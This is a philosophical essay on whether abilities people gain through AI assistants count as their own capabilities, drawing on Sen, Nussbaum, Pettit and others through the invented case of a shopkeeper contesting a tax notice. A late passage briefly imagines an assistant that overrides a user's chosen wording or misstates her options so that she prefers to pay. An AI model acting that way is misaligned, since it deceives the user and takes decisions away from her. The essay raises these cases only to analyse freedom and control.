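# Whether capabilities that depend on AI assistance belong to the person

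## Capabilities, and four senses in which one can be a person's own

The capability approach is a framework in economics and political philosophy for judging how well people's lives are going by what each person is actually able to do and be, rather than by how much money they have or how satisfied they feel. The economist Amartya Sen began it in the 1970s, and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum built a theory of basic justice on it. AI assistants complicate these judgments because people use them to do things they could not do alone, such as writing a formal letter in a language they barely read. Whether such an ability is the person's own depends partly on what an ability is and partly on the meaning of "own", which has several senses.

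The approach relies mainly on two terms. A *functioning* is something a person actually does or is, such as reading a letter or being healthy. A *capability* is a real opportunity to achieve a functioning if one chooses to. Sen (1985), in *The Standard of Living*, illustrated the difference with two hungry people, one who is very poor and has no alternative, and one who is fasting for religious reasons. Even if they are equally undernourished, and so have the same nutritional functioning, their capabilities differ because the person who is fasting could eat and the person who is poor could not. Records of their weight and meals alone would not reveal this difference.

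Options matter on this view even when nobody takes them up. Sen imagined someone who can choose among four ways of life, A, B, C and D, and chooses A. B, C and D then disappear. She goes on living as before, but Sen thought it reasonable to count the change as some loss in her standard of living. He also suggested describing functionings more finely, so that choosing A with B on offer and choosing A without it count as different functionings. Fasting then becomes a different functioning from starving. Nussbaum (2011), in *Creating Capabilities*, holds that options have value in themselves, and she rejects the habit in economics of valuing a set of options by the best use anyone could make of it.

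A real opportunity takes more than permission or ownership. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) describes someone who has the right to vote but lives 200 kilometres from the nearest polling station and has no means of getting there. She has the formal freedom to vote but lacks the capability. Similarly, a bicycle gives a good deal of mobility to someone who learned to ride as a child but very little to someone who never learned. Capability theorists use the term *conversion factor* for whatever determines how much functioning a person gets out of a resource. Conversion factors can be personal, such as physical condition or reading skill; social, such as norms against women cycling; or environmental, such as the state of the roads.

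### Basic, internal and combined capabilities

For Sen, then, a capability already depends on both the person and their surroundings. Brune, a philosopher at Greifswald, calls it a hybrid concept, with an internal and an external aspect. Nussbaum has separate terms for the internal part and for what a person starts out with.

*Basic capabilities* are the innate faculties that make later training possible. A newborn's capacity for language is one example, since she cannot speak yet but will learn to if people talk to her. Nussbaum cautions that nutrition and experience before birth already shape these faculties, so even a newborn's are not pure potential. She also denies that people with greater innate gifts have a claim to better treatment; if anything, those who need more help should get more. The label causes some confusion because Sen uses "basic capability" for the freedom to do the elementary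 things that keep a person out of serious deprivation. Robeyns (2014), in *Unpacking functionings and capabilities*, wondered whether "inborn capabilities" would have been a better term for Nussbaum's concept.

*Internal capabilities* are trained or developed states of a person, such as skills, knowledge, bodily fitness and confidence. Nussbaum's main example is Vasanti, a woman in the Indian state of Gujarat who escaped an abusive husband. Her internal capabilities include her sewing and political skills and her freedom from an earlier fear. These are states of Vasanti even though she did not develop them alone and they may change.

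*Combined capabilities* are internal capabilities together with the social, political and economic conditions in which the person can actually choose the functioning. They are what Sen means by capabilities, and Nussbaum's political goal is to bring everyone up to a threshold level of them. Robeyns writes the relation as a sum:

combined capabilities = internal capabilities + external circumstances

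On Nussbaum's account, therefore, nobody has a combined capability without the corresponding internal one. In her earlier work she called combined capabilities "external capabilities", but James Foster and Christopher Handy use that phrase for abilities that depend on access to another person's capabilities.

*Nature, Function, and Capability* (Nussbaum 1988), a paper on Aristotle, contains a more formal version. A person is internally capable of a function A at time t if and only if, given her make-up at t, she could choose to do A if the right circumstances arose. To have what Nussbaum would now call a combined capability, she must be internally capable of A at t, and nothing in her circumstances may impede or prevent her from exercising that capability. Because both definitions refer to a particular time, a person can have a combined capability on Monday and lack it on Tuesday when only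 her circumstances have changed.

Nussbaum separates internal from combined capabilities because a society can fail people in two ways. It can train people and then stop them from using what they learned. Many societies educate people well enough to speak on political matters and then repress speech, and an immigrant without legal rights may have every skill that politics requires but no way to take part. A society can also open opportunities to people it never trained. Nussbaum points to Indian states that let anyone participate but are terrible at delivering the schooling and health care that would enable poor people to do so. Gujarat has a high rate of political participation, but it has done much less for the education, information and confidence of the poor, of women and of religious minorities. The two failures need different remedies, since repealing a censorship law frees an educated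 dissident to speak but does little for someone who never learned to argue in public.

Nussbaum treats the distinction between internal and combined capabilities as a useful heuristic for finding out what a society has done well and badly, but she does not claim that it is sharp. People typically acquire an internal capability by some kind of functioning, as a swimmer does by swimming, and may lose it when they have no opportunity to function.

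### Marta's tax notice

An invented case illustrates these ideas. Marta keeps a small shop in a country whose official language she speaks well enough to serve customers but reads poorly. When a letter arrives from the tax office, she photographs it and asks an AI assistant on her phone, in her first language, what it is about. The assistant explains that the office wants more tax than she declared and that she has a month to object. Marta knows that the figure is wrong because the office has counted a supplier's refund as sales. She explains this and finds the bank record, and the assistant drafts an objection in the official language. She asks what each paragraph means, corrects a date and sends the letter. The office drops the extra charge.

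Without the assistant, Marta would have paid the bill. She might still pay it with the assistant's help available, if the sum is small and the shop is busy. But paying a bill she could contest differs from paying one she has no means of contesting, much as fasting differs from starving. If Sen is right that unused options have value, the assistant has added something to Marta's life even in a year when she contests no bills.

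Much depends on how one describes the functioning. Marta still hardly *reads the notice*, but with the assistant she *finds out what the notice demands* and *contests the notice*. These descriptions also fall in different places on Nussbaum's list of ten central capabilities, which a decent political order must secure to every citizen at some threshold level. Literacy is named under senses, imagination and thought, while contesting a tax bill comes closer to control over one's environment, which includes property rights on an equal basis with others. Anyone who says that the assistant "gave Marta the capability" should therefore specify which one.

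### Possession, location, control and credit

Suppose we agree to describe the functioning as contesting the notice. People who ask whether the ability to do this is Marta's own may want to know different things. An ombudsman who worries that small traders cannot defend themselves wants to know whether Marta can get an objection lodged and heard. That question does not concern her language teacher during lessons.

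The ombudsman's question is about *possession*, meaning whether Marta can contest if she chooses to. This is capability in Sen's sense, and she has it if deciding to contest would actually lead to a contest. Owning the phone is not enough, just as owning a bicycle does not guarantee that someone can get around. If Marta could not explain her accounts to the assistant, or if the tax office threw away every letter that looked machine-written, she would have the tool without the opportunity. In the story, she has both.

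*Location*, the teacher's concern, is whether the ability is a state of Marta herself. Nussbaum calls such abilities "internal capabilities." A rough test is to imagine Marta at the counter of the tax office with the bank record in her hand and no phone. Whatever she can still do there is in her, and that is quite a lot. She knows her books, she knows that a refund is not a sale, and she has the nerve to dispute an official letter. But she cannot read the notice or write the reply. So only some parts of "the ability to contest the notice" are states of Marta.

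The question of *control* is whether someone else can withdraw the ability. For a time, a loan from her brothers gave Vasanti a range of options in health and employment, but they could demand the money back whenever they liked and could also make her leave the home she shared with them. She later had a loan from SEWA, the Self-Employed Women's Association, and could keep up the payments as long as she worked regularly. Nussbaum uses the contrast to explain *capability security*, an idea she takes from Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit, who argue that people should be able to count on having their capabilities in the future. On a given day, Vasanti might have had the same skills and options under either loan, but the loans differed in who could end the arrangement. In Marta's case, the nearest counterpart to the brothers is the company that runs the assistant.

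The fourth sense is *credit*, which concerns whether a success is due to the person. Possession, location and control concern a standing ability, which Marta has or lacks even in months when no letter comes. Credit concerns a particular success, so there is no credit to assign until she has done something. It can also be shared. Marta supplied the facts and made the decision, and the assistant supplied the wording. Nussbaum's three kinds of capability don't settle who gets credit, which is unsurprising because her theory is about the opportunities that governments owe people. Her paper on Aristotle is more relevant. As Nussbaum reads him, Aristotle objected to arrangements that secure a right result, such as giving to others, through coercion rather than personal choice. The recipients may be just as well off, but the giver no longer chooses to give, and for Aristotle that is a loss of part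 of good human functioning. Credit requires more than choice, since a person can choose a result and leave all the work to somebody else, but it rests on a similar idea, that a person can contribute more or less to the same outcome.

### Glasses, a lawyer and a memorised phrase

Answering yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the others, as ordinary cases without AI show.

A short-sighted man who reads the newspaper through glasses can do so whenever he likes, so he clearly possesses the capability. Its location is divided, because his literacy is a state of him but the sharp image depends on the lenses. (By the definitions in Nussbaum's Aristotle paper, he has a *basic* capability of seeing well, since his constitution is fit for it given suitable means.) He has control, because he owns the glasses and the optician who sold them has no further say. Nobody would credit the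 optician with his reading of the newspaper. People rarely hesitate to call this man's reading his own, although part of what makes it possible is outside his body.

Suppose Marta hires a lawyer instead of using the assistant. She can contest the notice if she chooses, for as long as she can pay. The lawyer supplies all the legal skill and command of the official language. The lawyer might drop the case, though a contract and professional rules would normally make that difficult, and Marta could look for another lawyer. If a clever argument wins the objection, the lawyer gets the credit for the argument, and Marta gets some for deciding to fight and for knowing what the money was. She could truthfully say both "I contested it" and "my lawyer won it for me". The lawyer case is therefore like the glasses case in who has the capability, but differs in who gets the credit.

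The memorised phrase fails for a different reason. A cousin teaches Marta one sentence to say at the counter: "I object to this assessment, please review it." She learns it by heart without knowing what each word means. The sentence is now in her memory, and neither the cousin nor any company can take it back, so it does better than the lawyer on location and control. But when the clerk asks on what grounds she objects, Marta cannot follow the question. She can utter an objection but cannot contest the notice, if contesting includes giving a reason and answering a reply. If the clerk happens to notice the refund and cancels the charge anyway, Marta gets the result she wanted, but she earns only some credit for turning up and hardly any for the correction.

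## Where an AI tool fits in Nussbaum's definition

The assistant reads the tax notice and drafts the objection, neither of which Marta can do. This is a difficulty because, for Nussbaum, nobody has a combined capability without the corresponding internal one. She concludes that poor people in the Indian states that open politics to everyone but neglect schooling have neither the internal nor the combined capability, although the society has "done at least some things right". A phone with a good assistant on it might be a similar case. If Marta has no internal capability to contest a notice, she has no combined one either, even if objections go out in her name.

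Marta's internal capability could be her skill in using the assistant, with the assistant itself counted among the external conditions, like the post office. On another view, the assistant supplies part of the internal capability. A sceptic would say that Marta has no capability here and only receives a result.

### The assistant as a condition

Capability theorists usually count tools as external conditions. In *Taking a Capability Approach to Technology and Its Design*, Oosterlaken treats access to a car or bicycle as an external condition for moving about, and control over one's legs and trained driving skill as basic or internal capabilities. Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, likewise treat reading skill as part of the person and list technology as a separate component of a combined capability. By this classification, the assistant is one of Marta's external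 conditions, while her weak reading is a fact about her.

The skills needed to use an assistant are less obvious. Oosterlaken draws on the philosophers Houkes and Vermaas, who hold that a tool's function depends on a *use plan*, a series of actions with the tool that leads to some goal. Anyone who follows such a plan rationally must believe that she has the skills it requires and that her circumstances allow it. Marta's plan is to photograph the notice, ask what it says, compare the answer with her books, point out the refund and question the draft. This requires bookkeeping, some persistence and enough command of her first language to press for a better answer, but she doesn't need to read the official language. Oosterlaken would call an assistant that replied only in the official language *inappropriate* for Marta, meaning that it does not suit her abilities or circumstances, though it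 may be a good tool.

This view explains why the same subscription helps one trader more than another. It also keeps Nussbaum's point that a society has to train people as well as give them opportunities. Oosterlaken quotes the computer ethics writer Johnstone, who points out that a wheelchair may do nothing for a disabled person until someone adapts the buildings around her and she learns to operate it.

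If skill in using a tool is enough for an internal capability, the required skill can become very small. Suppose Pavel, a shopkeeper who keeps no proper books, gives an assistant access to his mail and bank account and tells it once to deal with the tax office. He has every skill that this use plan requires, so by this standard he is internally capable of contesting tax notices. Each improvement in assistants further reduces the skill such a capability requires. The formal definition in Nussbaum's paper on Aristotle does not rule this out, because a very good assistant could be one of the "right circumstances" it refers to. The best reason to doubt that Pavel has the capability is that contesting is something a person does, and he has only arranged for it to happen.

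Still, some capabilities need only a small internal part. Nussbaum infers from Gujarat's high rate of participation that the state has extended political capabilities to everyone, including the people whose education it neglected, though she admits that a capability is hard to detect in practice except through the functioning. Someone with little information can still vote, but contesting a tax assessment requires a reason, which Marta has and Pavel doesn't.

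### The assistant as a surrogate

Nussbaum qualifies her claim about combined capabilities two pages after making it. She holds that people with cognitive disabilities should have the same capabilities as everyone else, even if they must exercise some of them through a surrogate. If a person cannot develop enough capacity for choice on her own, the surrogate "may in some cases supply part of the internal capability". Her example is a surrogate who votes for someone who cannot make a choice at all. Part of an internal capability can therefore come from another person, even though Nussbaum introduced internal capabilities as states of the person who has them.

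If a human surrogate can do this, perhaps an assistant can as well. The comparison has some appeal because reading and drafting, unlike a postal service or a one-month deadline, are skills that people normally acquire by training. The language teacher was trying to teach Marta the skills that the assistant now supplies. The extended mind thesis, the claim that objects outside the body can be parts of a person's mind, might lead to the same conclusion without a comparison with disability.

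But Nussbaum makes this allowance for people who cannot develop the ability, and Marta could learn to read the official language if she had her evenings free. Being unable to learn it before the deadline does not qualify her, even though the definitions in the Aristotle paper concern what a person can do at a given time. Almost everyone is sometimes unable to read some letter, so if temporary inability were enough, a government could close its schools, hand out phones and claim to have provided the internal capabilities. The claim that there is no combined capability without an internal one would then rule out almost nothing.

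The two helpers also differ in that Nussbaum's surrogate voter makes a choice that the person cannot make, while Marta's assistant supplies only the language and leaves the choices to her. The comparison would be closer if a stroke had permanently destroyed her ability to read, because schooling could not restore it. Even then, the assistant would be substituting for her literacy, not her judgment.

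### A result without a capability

Some help gives a person a benefit without giving them a capability. If the tax office's own software detected the refund and cancelled the charge before Marta opened the letter, she would have the right bill but no choice to make, and Nussbaum's definition of "capability" includes the freedom to choose. With the assistant, Marta can contest the charge, pay it or throw the letter away.

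The sceptic can reply that having a choice is not enough when someone else does the skilled work. Whether this is right depends on the functioning. Nussbaum counts states as well as activities as functionings, and she says they need not be strenuous. Enjoying good health and lying peacefully in the grass both count. *Paying the right amount of tax* is similarly undemanding. Marta and Pavel each have the capability for it if asking the assistant would get the right amount paid.

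*Reading the notice* is different because nobody else can do it for her. When the assistant explains the notice, she learns what it says, just as she would if a cousin read it aloud, but she still lacks the capability to read. The sceptic is therefore right about this functioning.

*Contesting the charge* involves several activities, and Marta does the ones her case depends on. She notices the error, finds the proof and decides to object. She could not get the objection lodged without the assistant, but combined capabilities normally depend on conditions, and it makes sense to treat the assistant as one in her case. If she only forwarded the letter, as Pavel does, the sceptic's description would fit her too.

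A company that sells AI assistants therefore has a reason to prefer broad descriptions, because its product then counts as giving people more capabilities. Nussbaum's theory limits this advantage. Her list names literacy separately from control over one's environment, and she denies that anyone can reduce the central capabilities to a single numerical scale without distorting them. So Marta's new power to contest a bill does not make up for a school system that never taught her to read one.

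### Resources or personal characteristics

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, built a mathematical model of how AI can benefit people, extending Sen's notation. Anyone who applies it has to decide whether a tool belongs with the person's resources or with the person. It has these components:

- *x* is a vector, or list, of the commodities and resources a person has, and *X* is the set of all such vectors within her practical reach, including those she could obtain by buying or borrowing.
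- *c* is a vector of the characteristics that enable her to turn resources into functionings, such as strong legs, eyesight or knowledge of a written language. London and Heidari equate it with Nussbaum's basic and internal capabilities at the moment they are modelling.
- *s* is a vector of the relevant conditions of her society, such as its roads, libraries and norms. Sen's version had no separate term for these.
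- *f* is a pattern of use, a way of turning resources into functionings given *s* and *c*, and *F* is the set of patterns open to her.
- *b* is the vector of functionings that results, so *b* = *f*(*x*; *s*, *c*).

The person's freedom, *Q*, is the set of all the functioning vectors she could reach:

*Q* = { *b* ∈ *B* : *b* = *f*(*x*; *s*, *c*) for some *f* ∈ *F* and some *x* ∈ *X* }

*B* contains the functioning vectors that matter to some plausible plan of life she might adopt. When she chooses, she can select *x* and *f*, but *c* and *s* are fixed. London and Heidari place an AI system in *x* if, for example, she could buy it. They also treat information about how to use it as a resource, though someone who has practised until she no longer needs the instructions has presumably changed her *c*.

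For Marta, let *b* have three entries, each 1 or 0, for whether she reads the notice, understands what it claims and contests the charge. Suppose the office accepts only written objections and she has nobody else to help her. Without the assistant, she can only make out the sum and pay or ignore it, so her *Q* contains only (0, 0, 0). With the assistant in *x*, she can still do that, but she can also find out what the office claims and then either pay, which is (0, 1, 0), or object, which is (0, 1, 1). She cannot reach (0, 0, 1), because she can't object to the office counting her refund as sales until she knows that it did. No vector in *Q* begins with 1, because the assistant has not taught her to read.

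We could move the assistant from *x* to *c*, treating its skills as Marta's own characteristics. If we rewrite the patterns of use to match, the same inputs produce the same functionings, and the set does not change. The first entry would change only if we also held that the assistant's reading is now Marta's own.

| Position of the assistant | Marta's *Q* |
|---|---|
| Not available | {(0, 0, 0)} |
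| In *x* | {(0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1)} |
| In *c* | The same three vectors, or {(0, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0), (1, 1, 1)} if its reading counts as hers |
| Lost, from either position | {(0, 0, 0)} |

So we can't tell from *Q* alone where the assistant belongs, and its placement doesn't determine whether it benefits Marta. London and Heidari distinguish a weak benefit, such as a smart speaker saving someone from reaching for her phone, from a meaningful one, which secures basic capabilities or advances a person's considered plans. They suggest that generative AI could meaningfully benefit small business owners by letting them build web pages or adapt software using plain language. Help with a wrong tax bill could be meaningful for similar reasons.

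Whether the assistant belongs in *x* or *c* makes a difference when the company closes the service. *Q* shrinks to {(0, 0, 0)} either way. But if the assistant was in *x*, Marta herself is unchanged, as she would be if her bicycle were stolen, and a rival company's assistant could restore everything she had. If it was in *c*, she has lost an internal capability, much as if she had gone blind or forgotten a language.

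Whether the assistant belongs in *x* or *c* could even affect what society owes Marta. London and Heidari hold that everyone is entitled to a minimum level of certain fundamental capabilities, citing Nussbaum's ten. They write this minimum as θ(*c*) because some profound disabilities make the usual level of a capability impossible to reach. Otherwise, the minimum is the same for everybody, whatever their resources or society. If the assistant is in *x*, losing it does not change Marta's minimum, and she has the same claim to help as before if she falls below it. If the assistant is in *c*, her minimum could in principle change when the service closes. London and Heidari do not propose lowering anyone's minimum over a lost subscription, but this possibility is a good reason to keep the assistant in *x*, where they put it.

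Another reason not to count the assistant as part of *c* is to keep different kinds of help distinct. London and Heidari hold that it is always an ethical question whether to add to a person's resources, improve her characteristics, reform her society or combine these. For Marta, this might mean a phone, evening classes or a tax office that writes plainly and translates its letters. If the assistant were part of *c*, giving her a phone and teaching her to read would both count as improving her characteristics.

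A stolen bicycle may be too mild a comparison for a trader who has answered every official letter through an assistant for ten years. London and Heidari partly answer this objection. They write that when people rely on an AI system for tasks critical to their freedom or their plans, the dependence itself creates a high-stakes situation, because the system's faults become their problem. A great deal of Marta's *Q* can depend on one item in *x* without that item becoming part of Marta. But London and Heidari do not model how actions and capabilities affect each other over a whole life, so the calculation leaves out any effect of ten years of reliance on her *c*.

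### Doubts about the line between person and tool

Some theorists think that any division between a person's capability and its surroundings misdescribes what a capability is. Smith and Seward asked whether context enhances a capability from outside or is part of the capability itself, and argued that a capability arises from the interaction between a person's capacities and her position relative to others in society. Oosterlaken takes up their question and argues that technical artefacts can also be part of a capability. She uses Lawson's argument that technical objects extend what people can do only within networks of other things and people. In her example, a car is just a configuration of metal and wires until there are roads, petrol stations, traffic rules and driving schools.

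This conflicts less with treating the assistant as a condition than it seems to. On Oosterlaken's account, artefacts help to constitute the combined capability, which Nussbaum had already defined to include the conditions. So the assistant can be part of Marta's capability to contest without being part of Marta. Ratti and Graves reach a compatible position. They think one can separate capabilities from their conditions for analysis, but that anyone designing a policy has to consider them together.

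A proposal about brain–computer interfaces, which record brain activity and use it to control something such as a wheelchair or a robotic arm, goes further and introduces a mixed category. *Cyberbilities* are capabilities that come from "hybrid agency", in which agency is distributed across a person and a device connected to the brain. A cyberbility is the opportunity that results, such as being able to attend a wedding in the wheelchair, and not the skill of steering. The argument for the category is that the software learns to interpret the user's neural signals while the user learns to produce signals that it can interpret, and this training affects the whole central nervous system. Describing the device as a tool that fills a gap in an otherwise unchanged person is therefore too simple.

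The proposal also allows for trade-offs. A wheelchair that plans its own route gives its user mobility but takes over some of the planning, and at some point the loss of agency may outweigh the gain in mobility. Under the proposal, it therefore matters whether users can endorse the resulting action as their own and understand roughly what the device contributes.

Marta's phone does not create a cyberbility, because the definition requires a direct connection to the brain, but both questions are still useful in her case. She has gone through her draft paragraph by paragraph and can stand by it, while Pavel has not seen his. The label is less useful for the problem in Nussbaum's text, because it means that person and machine share the agency but does not settle whether the person's share is an internal capability.

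A more general objection is that technologies change capabilities as well as serving as means to them. Calling a tool a means assumes that we can say what the capability is before asking which tools serve it. But writing gave people an external memory and influenced how they think, and social networking sites affect what people understand by affiliation, one of the ten capabilities on Nussbaum's list. If humans had wings, we might come to see flying as central to a human life and taking someone's wings away as a violation. Ratti and Graves accept part of this objection. They hold that technologies expand capabilities, reshape the institutions in which people use them and influence what people take a capability to be, and they expect AI to do the same. For instance, once most traders in Marta's country use assistants, the tax office might start sending longer notices, and "dealing with official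 letters" might come to mean questioning a machine's account of them.

The objection is a good reason not to treat today's description of a functioning as final, but it does not remove the need for one. A council choosing this year between paying for phones and paying for evening classes still needs to know which capability each would provide. By today's description of reading, a person who has the notice explained to her has not read it.

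The distinction also blurs over time. Nussbaum concedes that it is not sharp, since people gain internal capabilities through use and can lose them without it. London and Heidari similarly say, of an adult who learns to read a second language, that a pattern of use becomes a characteristic in *c* if it is repeated often enough. The assistant can therefore be a condition Marta needs to contest this notice and also change the abilities she brings to the next one. If she keeps asking what each paragraph means and comparing the answer with the original, she may learn the official words for "refund" and "assessment" and begin to read the notices herself. But she may get out of practice at disputing a figure if she starts approving drafts without looking at them, and after some years her position may be much like Pavel's.

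## Abilities a person has through someone else's help

It is doubtful whether Pavel can contest a notice, because he leaves all the contesting to his assistant. But people owe much of what they have to the efforts of others. Long before AI assistants existed, capability theorists disagreed about how to count such help in cases involving babies, unconscious patients and the police.

### Cohen's charge and Sen's reply

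In 1993 the philosopher G. A. Cohen accused Sen of having an "athletic" picture of human life, in which people do well only if they bring about their successes themselves. Cohen agreed with Sen that neither a person's goods nor her satisfaction is the right measure of how well she is doing. He thought the right measure was what goods do for people, which lies between the two and which he called *midfare*. Some midfare comes from a person's own activity, but a lot of it does not. *Athletic Policy, Passive Well-Being* (Begon 2015) lists Cohen's examples: food nourishes a baby who exercises no capability, and an adult can be healthy because she lives where there is no malaria, or be nourished by a drip.

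Cohen thought Sen had confused two senses of "capability". Sen's argument was a reason to care about all of midfare, but he called all of it "capability" and then read the word in its narrower sense, which implies freedom. That reading left out benefits people receive without doing anything to get them. In the tax office example, Cohen's point is that a correct bill is good for both Marta and Pavel, however little either of them did to get it.

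Sen replied that he had never intended any athleticism and that words like "capability" and "achieving" had misled Cohen. Other people's choices can help someone live as she would like, and public policy can greatly enlarge what she can achieve. He had already developed a concept for this in a 1983 paper on liberty. A person has *indirect liberty* in some matter if the outcome follows what she would have chosen, even if someone else makes the choice. Sen's example is an unconscious patient who had wanted to avoid a certain treatment. Her doctors think she is less likely to recover without it, but they respect her wish. Sen held that they serve her liberty even though she controls nothing at that moment. Similarly, police who prevent street crime serve the liberty of someone who does not want to be mugged.

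Cohen objected that Sen often spoke of indirect freedom when a person's preference merely happened to be satisfied. If a swamp dries up and the malaria goes with it, the villagers have what they wanted, but it seems odd to say that they are freer because they wanted it. Begon sides with Cohen about freedom, which she thinks requires control, but defends the capability approach in another way. She argues that benefits a person receives passively can improve her life, but that a government has a special reason to promote control, because a state that hands out whatever it judges to be good for people does not respect them as agents with their own goals. On this view, a tax office that corrected its own mistakes would make Marta better off, but the state should still make sure that she can object.

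### Pettit's two conditions

The unconscious patient and the villagers differ in how their wishes relate to the result. In *Capability and Freedom*, Pettit (2001) uses this difference to defend Sen. He distinguishes *decisive choice*, where a person's act of choosing settles what happens, from *decisive preference*, where her disposition to choose settles it, whether or not she acts. For him, freedom requires only decisive preference, so a person can be free without acting, but freedom still requires more than getting what she wants.

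First, the person's preference must be the reason why the result occurs. If the doctors withhold the treatment only because the hospital has run out of the drug, the patient gets what she wanted by luck. Second, the result must follow her preference whichever option she prefers, a condition Pettit calls *content-independence*. Doctors who would withhold the treatment even from a patient who had begged for it are not being guided by her wishes. Pettit's main argument for the condition concerns a prisoner who would rather be at large. If getting the option one prefers were enough for freedom, he could free himself by coming to like prison. (Pettit adds that the result must not depend on anyone's favour, which bears on who can withdraw the help.)

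Pettit allows the helper to act for different reasons. The helper may follow the person's current wishes or her past instructions, may fear dismissal, or may simply be satisfying somebody with similar tastes. In the last case she has only *virtual* control. The arrangement runs without her attention, but she goes along with it because it gives her what she wants, and she would have it changed if it stopped. Pettit thinks the police example works this way as long as citizens in general want safe streets, the police act for that reason, and the public would force them to change if they stopped.

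### A weak appeal, or none

Marta's letter does not show whether her assistant meets these conditions. She wanted a full objection and it drafted one, but an assistant that wrote a full objection for every customer would have produced the same letter. We need to know what her assistant would have drafted if she had wanted something else.

Suppose the inspector is a regular customer and Marta would rather not accuse him of a mistake. She asks the assistant for two polite lines that request another look at the figure and don't mention the refund. This is a weak appeal and will probably fail. An assistant that tells her so and then writes the two lines leaves the decision with her, since advice is compatible with decisive preference. If it keeps putting the refund back into the draft, she gets a full objection whichever she prefers. An assistant that gives way only after six rounds of argument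 falls between these cases. Pettit says content-independence comes in degrees, depending on how easily a person can get each option, so this assistant would partly meet the condition.

If Marta wants no appeal, she can do nothing, because nothing reaches the tax office unless she sends it. Pavel's assistant acts on a standing instruction, so an objection goes out unless he stops it. Delegation alone does not rule out virtual control, since the unconscious patient has delegated everything. Pavel could have virtual control over whether objections go out if he would notice an unwelcome one and change the instruction. But he keeps no proper books and does not look at the letters. He could hardly tell an objection worth making from a hopeless one, or know that the assistant had conceded a sum he did not owe. A trader who gave the same instruction and read a monthly summary would be in a much better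 position. She still would not be contesting the notice the way Marta does, but whether somebody contests it would depend on her.

If Marta asked for a forged receipt, a decent lawyer would refuse, and so should an assistant. That refusal does not show that she lacks the capability to contest, because the condition applies to a particular set of options that never included forgery. By contrast, an assistant that refused to help with any dispute against a public authority would remove the option to contest.

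A harder problem is that Pettit's conditions start from a preference the person already has. The patient had formed hers before the doctors took over, but Marta decides what she wants partly based on what the assistant tells her. If it wrongly tells her that the office rejects all objections, she will probably prefer to pay. The assistant then does what she prefers, and would have drafted an objection if she had preferred that, so it meets both conditions. Yet she has lost much of what made the assistant useful. A cousin who misread the letter to her could cause the same loss. When a helper explains a situation as well as acting in it, we need a further condition that the explanation is accurate enough for the person to form a preference about her actual options.

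### External capabilities

Economists have also asked what kind of capability a person has when the help comes from someone close to them. In *External Capabilities*, Foster and Handy (2008) describe a farmer who uses the internet to follow crop prices at nearby markets, so that he can get a better price from middlemen or avoid them. He regularly shares what he finds with a neighbouring farmer, who is a good friend. Both can now sell on better terms, although the second farmer has no internet connection of his own.

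Foster and Handy propose a separate category for abilities like the second farmer's, the *external capability*, which is an ability to function that depends on access to another person's capabilities. They contrast it with two familiar kinds. *Individual* capabilities, such as being able to read, belong in some sense to the person. *Socially created* ones depend on norms or on public provision, as with schools, health care and buses. The second farmer's ability to learn crop prices is hardly individual, because it depends on a friendship that might end. It isn't purely socially created either, because it depends on this particular friend's willingness to share. A young child's health is a similar case. The child can do almost nothing to stay healthy, so its ability to be healthy cannot be an individual capability. Its mother may rely on a public clinic, but the child's prospects depend most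 directly on its relationship with her.

The category also differs from the capabilities of groups such as unions and credit associations. People form these groups to do what none of them could do alone, and the capabilities disappear with the group, whereas the first farmer can look up prices whether or not he shares them. The ability he shares is also broader than his own use of it. If the two men grow different crops, the second farmer has no use for the first's prices, but he still benefits because his friend can look up other prices for him.

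Foster and Handy give an example very close to Marta's case, an immigrant family that may find a new country easier to live in once a child has learned the local language at school. If a daughter read Marta the tax notice and wrote the reply, Marta would have an external capability to deal with official letters. The assistant does the same work, but it does not give her an external capability by their definition, because no other person's capabilities are involved. They distinguish external capabilities from simply buying food at a market or accepting government provision, and paying for a subscription looks more like buying at a market. With her phone, Marta resembles the *first* farmer, whose ability they call individual, or perhaps socially created, although he depends on equipment and a network.

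This classification is awkward. The first farmer presumably reads the prices and works out for himself where to sell, while Marta's assistant reads and writes for her. She is closer to the second farmer in what she cannot do for herself. Foster and Handy wondered whether skills like literacy might be easier to share than higher-order capabilities like reasoning. Pavel's assistant has to find the grounds for an objection, so it would supply some reasoning as well.

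Jackson (2014), in *External capabilities and the limits to social policy*, finds the scheme awkward for a different reason, because its "external" category excludes capabilities that come from formal groups, which are if anything the most external. He prefers to divide capabilities into two kinds. A person keeps her internal capabilities when she moves or changes jobs, but loses her external ones when she leaves a certain social context or that context is withdrawn. Marta's ability to deal with official letters is therefore external, whether it comes from a daughter or a subscription. Jackson's version is easier to apply to AI, but it puts job skills that need a suitable employer in the same category as a friend's favours, so it no longer captures what was distinctive about the second farmer.

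### Counting people who live with a reader

An earlier measure of literacy takes this kind of help into account. The usual literacy rate is the share of adults who are literate, so it treats all illiterate adults alike. Basu and Foster (1998), in *On measuring literacy*, object that a literate member is a kind of public good for the rest of the household. If an agricultural adviser leaves a brochure about a new crop variety, an illiterate farmer whose wife can read has access to what it says. Basu and Foster call him a *proximate illiterate*, and they call an illiterate person who lives with nobody who can read an *isolated illiterate*. They expected a measure that separates the two to predict the spread of new farming methods better than the usual rate does.

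Chakravarty and Majumder (2005), in *Intersociety Literacy Comparisons*, set out the formula:

effective literacy rate = *A* + α*P*

Here *A* is the proportion of adults who are literate and *P* is the proportion who are proximate illiterates. Each proximate illiterate counts as a fraction α of a literate person, where α is between 0 and 1, and isolated illiterates count as zero. Researchers have to estimate α from data.

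Chakravarty and Majumder use a sample society of nine adults in three households. Neither of the two adults in the first household can read. The second has two readers and one non-reader, and the third has one reader and three non-readers. Three adults are therefore literate, four are proximate illiterates and two are isolated. With α set at ½ for illustration, the effective literacy rate is 3/9 + ½ × 4/9 = 5/9, or about 0.56, compared with an ordinary rate of 0.33. The table adds three possible changes, each starting from the original society.

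| Situation | Literate | Proximate | Isolated | Ordinary rate | Effective rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original society | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| Non-reader in the second household moves out to live alone | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| One adult in the first household learns to read | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| One non-reader in the third household learns to read | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.44 | 0.61 |

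When the non-reader moves out, the effective literacy rate falls because one person has lost a helper, even though nobody's skills have changed. Teaching someone in the first household raises that rate three times as much as teaching someone in the third, because the pupil's partner also gains access to a reader. Basu and Foster therefore expected their measure to shift policy towards spreading literacy more evenly across households.

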